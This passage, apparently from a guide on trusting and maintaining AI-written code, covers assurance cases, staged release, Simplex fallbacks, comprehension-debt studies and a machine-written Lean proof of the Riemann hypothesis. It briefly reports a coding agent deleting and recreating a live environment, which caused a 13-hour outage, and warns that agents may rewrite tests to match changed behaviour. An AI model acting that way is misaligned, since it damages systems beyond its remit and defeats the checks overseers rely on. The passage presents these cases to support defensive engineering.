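|---|---|
| Claim | For bonuses of zero or more and teams of 1 to 500 people, the function pays out the exact total, and no two payments differ by more than a penny. |
| Evidence | 1. The function gave correct results for 10,000 past bonuses, which the team drew at random and hid from the agent. 2. The payroll system checks both parts of the claim before each payment and stops if either fails. 3. An AI reviewer found no faults. In a trial, it missed 30% of planted faults. |
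| Assumptions | Future bonuses will resemble past ones. Another part of the system blocks negative bonuses. |
| Known doubts | The reviewer uses the same model as the agent, so it may share the agent's mistakes. Nobody knows why the people listed first get the extra pennies. |
| Decision | The head of payroll accepts the function for bonuses but not for repayments. The team will review this decision if the code, the programming language or the bonus rules change. |

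The claim is narrow to match the evidence. If the first assumption is true, the tests support a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, by the 3/n rule. The check before each payment is stronger evidence because it does not depend on that assumption. If the function fails, staff are paid late rather than wrongly. The AI review adds little, for the reason given under the known doubts. The question about extra pennies does not affect the claim, but it may point to an intent gap, so someone should ask the people who set the bonus policy.

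Rahman and colleagues propose a similar record for code review, linking each important change to a claim, its context, the checks and a responsible person. The record would distinguish tests that an agent had only generated from tests whose expected answers someone had checked independently. For routine changes, they suggest only a brief summary. They have not tested whether such records improve decisions.

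An assurance case can also give false comfort if its writers assume the conclusion from the start. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A team can guard against this by asking someone with no stake in the release to add to the known doubts before anyone signs. For split_bonus, that person might try to get a negative bonus past the part of the system meant to block it.

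## Running and changing code that nobody fully understands

A team can have good reasons to rely on a program and still be wrong, because the team's evidence covers only the situations somebody thought to check. Before running code that nobody fully understands, engineers can limit the damage it could do. They also have to plan for changing it later.

### Limiting the damage

A program can damage only what it has permission to change. A payroll program has to read hours and pay rates and propose payments, but it doesn't need to edit bank details or delete records. The agents that maintain software need limits too. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a tool that customers use to calculate costs. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which made the tool unavailable for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report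 quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer. Without permission to delete anything, the agent would have had to stop or ask.

Staged release means giving a new version to a few users first, and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company pays 100 of its 10,000 employees with a new payroll program and checks the results. If a fault affects one employee in 50, the chance that it affects at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. For a fault that affects one employee in 1,000, the chance is under 10%. The first group should therefore include unusual cases, such as people who work abroad.

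Some faults stay hidden even after a full release. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft installed in July 2026 on the servers that handle traffic to its office software. The fix contained a fault that made servers lock up under one kind of load. Nobody noticed the fault for more than three months, until an outage in November. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

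Staged release also delays security fixes. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, describes IT teams hurrying to fix flaws that AI systems had found, sometimes with patches that caused new failures. Banks and the US National Security Agency reportedly blamed outages in November 2026 on such rushed fixes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Waiting leaves a known flaw open to attackers, but shortening the stages is usually a better compromise than skipping them.

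Runtime checks, like the check that every bonus adds up exactly, test each output before it takes effect. A rough limit helps even when nobody can easily work out the right answer. For example, the system could hold the payroll for inspection if the total differs from last month's by more than 5%. This would catch a fault that doubled everyone's pay, but not one that moved £20 from one employee to another.

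Engineers also need a quick way to return to the previous version. They have to keep it ready to run, make sure it can read any data the new version has written, and practise the switch before they need it. Switching back restores the old program but does not undo what the new one has already done, such as sending payments.

### A simple fallback

When a program controls a machine, damage can happen before anyone has time to react. The Simplex architecture pairs the complex program with a much simpler fallback that people understand. A decision module monitors the system and switches control to the fallback when the system is about to leave its safe range. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the complex part can be a neural network or even a human pilot.

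Suppose an AI-written program controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the tank overflows if the water rises above 100 cm. The program times the filling to save electricity, using a method nobody can follow. The fallback only closes the valve. The water rises by at most 2 cm a second, and the valve takes five seconds to close. The decision module checks the level once a second.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives a rule for when to switch. The decision module works out what could happen if the complex program kept control for one more interval and the fallback then took over. If the system could leave the safe range at any point, the fallback takes over now. For the tank, the calculation is:

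```
one more second of the AI-written program:    1 × 2 =  2 cm
five seconds while the valve closes:          5 × 2 = 10 cm
highest acceptable level at a check:   100 − 2 − 10 = 88 cm
```

The decision module therefore switches to the fallback whenever the measured level is above 88 cm. It can switch back once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains. If it also switched back at 88 cm, control could switch back and forth every few seconds, so the engineers might set the return level at 80 cm.

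With this arrangement, the tank cannot overflow whatever the AI-written program commands, and the team can replace that program without redoing the calculation. The guarantee depends on the sensor, the valve, the fallback and the decision module all working correctly. *S3A* puts the fallback and the decision module on a separate chip, so that malware in the main computer cannot alter them. The figures used in the calculation also have to stay accurate. If someone fits a pump that raises the water 3 cm a second, the limit drops to 82 cm, and a team that keeps the old limit could let the tank overflow.

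A second complex program would usually make a worse fallback than a simple one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary duplication does not protect against design faults that the copies share. However, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one case study, their system prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

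The method works only if there is a safe state to fall back on and sensors can detect the danger in time. Closing a valve is safe, at least until the tank runs dry, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. As a cruder fallback, a payroll team can pay everyone the same as last month and correct the differences later.

### Comprehension debt

Containment gives a team time, but someone will eventually have to change the program. That is harder if the team has a lot of comprehension debt, the gap between the code it runs and the code its members understand. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) argues that this debt is harder to notice than technical debt, the future cost of quick and untidy work. Untidy code slows people down every day, whereas code that nobody understands can look clean and pass its tests. Osmani cites Margaret-Anne Storey's account of a student team that, by its seventh week,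 could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain the reasons for its design decisions.

Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, replies that debt, like a mortgage, can be worth taking on. A start-up still looking for customers may sensibly gain speed now and accept harder maintenance later. Haldar adds that nobody understands everything beneath their own code, down to the processor, and that good abstractions let people forget those details safely. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants people to understand every line. It applies less well to code from agents, since in most cases, as Haldar concedes, people cannot yet rely on it as they rely on a compiler's output.

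### Evidence from two trials

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much programmers learn from working with AI help. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o-based chat assistant that was able to write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

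The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is 15.4% of 27. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the two averages as 50% and 67%, which would make the gap about 4.6 points. The gap is large by any of these figures, and it was widest on debugging questions. Participants without the assistant ran into more errors while programming (a median of three, compared with one), and solving those errors may have taught them more. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

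Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the stronger programmers may have asked for less code.

Other trials found conflicting average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations. In trials by Liu and others, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later performance, with the losses concentrated among people who asked for solutions.

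*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next person to change. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. They took a median of 136 minutes if the earlier developer had used AI and 173 minutes otherwise, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). Code quality and test coverage were almost the same in both groups.

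Borg and colleagues could have missed a medium-sized effect. They had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting one. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are estimates from memory. The lead researcher also works for CodeScene, the company whose product measured the code's quality.

The results of the two trials can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Shen and Tamkin measured something close to Naur's theory of a program, the understanding in a programmer's head, while Borg and colleagues measured how easily someone new to the code could work with it. An engineer may learn little from producing code that a newcomer could pick up fairly easily. If so, a team with comprehension debt can still learn its code when it needs to, at least if the program is small. The application in Borg's trial began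 with only about 2,500 lines.

Neither trial tested today's coding agents, which write whole changes with much less human involvement. The trials also did not follow a team for months as unread changes accumulated, or count the faults that reached users. Borg and colleagues cite a study of 806 GitHub projects by He and others, which found that development sped up after projects adopted the AI editor Cursor, but code complexity and quality warnings rose substantially.

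Surveys are more pessimistic but provide weaker evidence. *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (InfoQ, 2026) describes a survey which found that AI agents had moved the bottleneck from writing code to debugging and understanding it. Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, a company whose business is finding the causes of software faults. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI code. Human-written code also causes outages, so that figure alone doesn't show whether AI code is riskier.

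### Repairing or regenerating

Suppose a new law requires overtime pay from the 38th hour of the week instead of the 40th. The maintainer of an opaque payroll program can edit it by hand, have an AI system edit it, or have an AI system rewrite the whole program from an updated specification.

Editing by hand is the slowest choice, but the maintainer learns how that part of the program works and stays in practice. Haldar cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in a 1983 paper on industrial automation that machines take over the routine work and leave people with rare emergencies they have had little practice handling. Editing by hand is most worthwhile for small changes to important code that will need changing again.

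An AI agent can work faster and search the whole program for places that depend on the old limit. The maintainer should ask for a test that fails before the edit and passes afterwards, and should stop the agent from changing existing tests without approval. Osmani warns that an agent can change a program's behaviour and then update hundreds of tests to match. If that happens, passing tests show only that the program and the tests agree.

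Regenerating code is attractive when the old code has become too tangled to edit. The engineer Charity Majors, quoted by Willison (2026), says lines of code have gone from treasured to "disposable and regenerable". Haldar thinks people can already treat the specification as the source for some kinds of application, and the code as something to throw away and rebuild.

Regenerating code from a specification can change behaviour that users depend on but nobody wrote down. Osmani points out that two engineers working from one specification will produce programs with many visible differences. A regenerated split_bonus, for example, could give the extra pennies to different people unless the specification defines who should get them. Even the Bun port, in which agents had the old code and a huge test suite, introduced 19 known faults. Before switching, the team should run the old and new versions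 on recorded inputs and either accept each difference or add a requirement to the specification.

For most systems already in use, small AI repairs with strong tests are the sensible default. Regeneration suits small programs with complete specifications and outputs that are cheap to check. To keep all three choices available, a team needs to store more than the code:

- The specification, updated with every change. Without it, nobody can regenerate the program or judge whether a repair is right.
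- The tests, including one for every fault that users have found. Regeneration discards old fixes, so the same faults can return.
- The reasons for decisions. If the company gives the extra pennies to its longest-serving staff on purpose, a maintainer needs to know before reordering the list.
- The designs the team rejected, and why. Otherwise an agent might later suggest one of them again, such as rounding each bonus share to the nearest penny.

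### Moonwell's pricing error

In February 2026, an AI-assisted code change caused a costly failure at Moonwell, a service where users borrow cryptocurrency against deposits of other cryptocurrency. Moonwell's lending software gets currency prices from a component called a price oracle. After the change, the oracle valued one unit of the currency cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a core Moonwell contributor submitted the change, with Claude Opus 4.6 credited as co-author.

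The lending software followed its rules but used the wrong price. Traders seized 1,096 cbETH, worth $2.44 million, that borrowers had deposited, and others borrowed cbETH against almost no collateral (cryptonewz, 2026). Moonwell ended up with about $1.78 million in bad debt.

In a statement quoted by ForkLog, Moonwell said that its risk manager had cut the cbETH borrowing limit to 0.01 as soon as the problem was discovered. That limited further losses, but the team could not quickly correct the price because the change required a vote and a five-day waiting period. Such a delay can also protect users from hasty or malicious changes.

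A simple runtime check could have stopped the error. If the software had been set to pause lending in any currency whose price appeared to fall by half or more between two updates, a fall of more than 99.9% would have triggered the pause. A real market crash might also trigger it, but a person could then look at the price and resume lending.

The security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Moonwell had also lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 after a different currency was mispriced. Its weak protection against wrong prices therefore seems a more important cause of the $1.78 million loss than Claude's part in writing the code.

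Outsiders often cannot tell how far AI contributed to a failure. According to a Financial Times account summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents before a meeting about outages at Amazon's shop in March 2026, but someone deleted the reference. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Last Week in AWS calls this a poor defence because Amazon had too few safeguards to stop one person's mistake from spreading.

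### Who answers for a failure

Safety standards apply equally to code that a machine wrote. The aviation standard DO-178C requires evidence linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and linking the code back to the requirements. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. People other than the developers must also do much of the checking. A team could hardly meet this standard with a program it cannot follow.

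IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, is more permissive. It allows manufacturers to use "software of unknown provenance", which includes existing software without adequate development records, if they specify what the software must do and manage the risk that a failure could harm a patient. Code that an AI system has just written for the device does not fit this category neatly, but the manufacturer is responsible for the whole device whether or not the code fits.

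The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect once the injured person has shown that one is likely. A company that cannot explain its own code would probably struggle to rebut that presumption.

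In American law, a supplier's liability varies between states and often depends on contracts or on whether the supplier took reasonable care. A supplier that did not read the code is not automatically careless, and records of tests, staged release and a working fallback would help show that it took care. A supplier is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the machine, and the California statute mentioned earlier rules out that defence.

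Within a company, the blame may fall on one person. The Pragmatic Engineer blames the engineer who lets a tool run out of control, not the tool. Seemann expects people to accept this risk. He compares them with Danish drivers, who since June 2026 have been allowed to use Tesla's self-driving system on condition that they remain responsible for the car. Bainbridge's argument implies that such people are poorly prepared to step in, because the automation has taken away the practice they would need. Engineers who have to approve code they cannot explain therefore have good reason to insist first on limited permissions and a tested fallback.

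## A worked case: the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and made it public on 20 November 2026. He published 175,187 Lean files, containing about 17 million lines with almost no comments, and a four-page note, but no paper. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), he admitted in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Lean's community nevertheless certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

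### What the hypothesis states

Bernhard Riemann put forward the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the sum

```
1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...
```

and a standard method extends it to every other complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It also equals zero at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis states that all of these have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers.

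The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from the usual estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error grows only about as fast as the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error in the estimate to about 1.1 million.

Alpöge also proved the matching statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathematicians call this the generalized Riemann hypothesis, though they often also use that name for wider families of functions that the proof does not cover.

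### Reading the statement

Eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any machine-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement and not some other? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean's kernel?

Only people could answer the first question. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined before the proof existed. In plain words it reads:

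```
for every complex number s:
    if zeta(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, ..., and s is not 1,
    then the real part of s is 1/2
```

A person has about twenty lines to read, including the statements about Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains each condition by removing it. For example, if the statement did not exclude −2, −4, −6 and so on, it would be false, because −2 is a zero whose real part is not 1/2.

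The formal statement also excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version returns about −0.977 there. The first formal statement that David Loeffler announced did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value is not 0, so the exclusion turned out to make no difference, but experts had still left a possible intent gap in a one-line specification of a famous problem.

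The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release, so they had not received the same scrutiny. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make both false, because some of these functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0.

### Running the checks

The other three questions could be answered by computer. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that all the files compiled without errors. He also confirmed that the underlying Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

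Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the results of a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo, which finished on 21 November:

- All 175,187 files compiled.
- The proof's five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no hidden assumption stood in for a hard step.
- Lean's kernel accepted every file when it went through the compiled proof again.
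- The independent checker nanoda went through the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved statements) that the theorems depend on, and found no errors.

Even a valid proof could have proved the wrong statement, because the code might have redefined the zeta function somewhere in its 17 million lines so that the theorem became easy. To rule this out, volunteers put the official statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

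The choice of checkers mattered more because people had found flaws in Lean's kernel and in nanoda during the summer. Joachim Breitner created a checker called con-leche in response to such flaws, as he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). It comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean unless somebody asked it to. But the extra check was quick, taking just over three minutes for the whole proof on Sutherland's machine.

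No checker rejected the proof, but some of the checks needed a second attempt. The checker lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche could not handle one definition in the proof and gave no verdict.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November, before all the checks had finished. The official comparison tool had confirmed the statement, but the next morning it was still running the proof through Lean's kernel. Maier reports that Buzzard was waiting for this run. By then Lean's kernel had accepted each file separately and four independent checkers had accepted the proof, so the unfinished run mostly repeated earlier checks.

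### Shortening the proof

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorem did not use. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that their project, rh-trim, could remove at most about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The proof contained little unused code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the files, notes that every file except the last is imported by at least one other. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including a great deal of established mathematics that was not yet in Mathlib.

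On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof he had produced with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. A readable edition has about 300,000 lines and comes with documentation and a guide. Claude wrote all of the Lean code and the documentation, while the people gave direction and advice. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, but the new version takes one to two hours on an ordinary machine that already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

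Sernau said he could not reveal much about the method, but he explained that he had replaced defined terms with their definitions, which gave one long, flat proof, then looked for simplifications and packed the result up again. This exposes waste that spans several files. Suppose one file of a payroll program calculates net pay by subtracting tax, and another adds the tax back to recover gross pay. Neither file looks wasteful alone, but with both calculations written out in one place, the tax cancels. Other parts of the proof needed completely new arguments, including one that removed the material on Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory. A tool that only deletes code cannot simplify across files in this way or produce new arguments.

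Others may have been close to the same result. Jay quotes a developer who had completed about 70% of a rewrite in 35,000 lines, using a single OpenAI agent on a $100 subscription.

Nobody had to show that the new proof worked like the old one, because any valid proof of the same theorems was enough. Rubinstein had checked the compact edition by 26 November. All 794 files compiled, the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and all six kernels in the official comparison tool accepted the proof in a five-hour run. Rubinstein's computers did not allow the tool to run in its sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

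A small question remains about whether the statement means the same thing in both releases. The file of statements is identical, but the releases use different versions of Mathlib, which supplies the definitions of its terms. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. The top-level definitions match, but some lower-level ones differ. Software teams face the same risk when they update a library, because a specification's meaning can change while its text stays the same.

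### Explaining the proof

In his note, Alpöge put the length of a version in ordinary mathematical prose at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. A document of either length would be useless as an explanation, so other people began to write shorter ones.

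The treemap draws each file as a rectangle and colours it by field of mathematics. It helps readers navigate the files, but its labels are rough guesses. The program that assigned the fields agreed with a language model's reading of the same files only about half the time. The links between the files and the steps in Alpöge's note come from one reader, who relied on searches and partial reading.

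*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps, which in simplified form are:

1. Methods from several branches of number theory give an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The limit holds throughout ranges that run from a number Y to Y^1.5, and such ranges occur beyond any number one cares to name.
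2. A zero to the right of the line would be incompatible with that limit, so there are none.
3. The non-trivial zeros lie symmetrically about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Lean separately confirmed that the hypothesis follows if the limit holds, so a reader can accept the limit for now and study the rest. The atlas links only 107 declarations to the source code, and the proof has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

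Rubinstein went further in a draft he wrote with the help of Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The draft, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, covers only the zeta function and uses the language of classical number theory. In it, he derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. He proves the estimates from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright.

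The draft could be wrong even though the Lean proof has been checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow did not match the written one. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses could likewise contain an error that the Lean proof does not. Somebody could test each hypothesis, as an engineer tests an explanation of a program, by writing it in Lean and trying to derive it from the released code.

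### How much people understand

Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Three days later Jay reported that no mathematician had read even the short version all the way through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths, 4 December) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk by Thorne, a number theorist. So people were working hard to understand the argument, but the only long exposition by then was a draft missing its central part.

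Brian Conrad, a number theorist, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He argues that producing a proof once required understanding it, but no longer does. "Now the work on RH can begin," he concludes. One of his readers adds that mathematicians accept the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, although nobody understands all of it. The comparison is imperfect because people wrote that proof and understood their own parts of it. Still, Persiflage has the stronger argument, since Alpöge did not ask anyone to take the proof on trust and did not hide what he had failed to understand.

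Specialists know that Alpöge's theorem is proved but cannot follow the argument. They can read a rival proof released on the same day, but do not know whether it is right. Alessandro Masullo wrote that proof, a 940-page draft for the generalized hypothesis, without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it. Conrad had already spent months studying the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil noted that readers using AI models to look for errors had reported problems. Persiflage doubts that the draft will succeed, but gives such reports little weight because AI models often raise serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

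Mathematicians can already use the theorem without understanding its proof. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption. To extend the method to the wider families of functions, mathematicians will probably need to understand the ideas behind it, much as Naur's programmers needed the theory of a compiler before they could extend the compiler well.

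### What carries over to software

A software team can work in the same order. People first check the statement, then machines check the proof, and any shorter version has to pass the same checks.

It can also isolate the difficult step, as the atlas does. If engineers can prove that a payroll program is correct as long as one opaque function meets a short contract, they can focus their reading and testing on that function.

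Engineers would find it much harder to get a specification this short and settled. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and mathematicians had agreed on what it meant for more than a century. Payroll rules fill many pages, leave cases undecided and change with the law. A company could use a machine to check that its payroll program meets a formal version of those rules, but its staff would have to read far more than twenty lines, and no experts would have examined those lines years in advance.

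A program also has to meet more requirements than a proof. Sernau could replace whole arguments because only the theorems had to stay the same, but people rely on a program's speed and on behaviour its specification leaves out. The lessons therefore apply best to small components with short, stable specifications, such as a sorting routine or a program that checks certificates.
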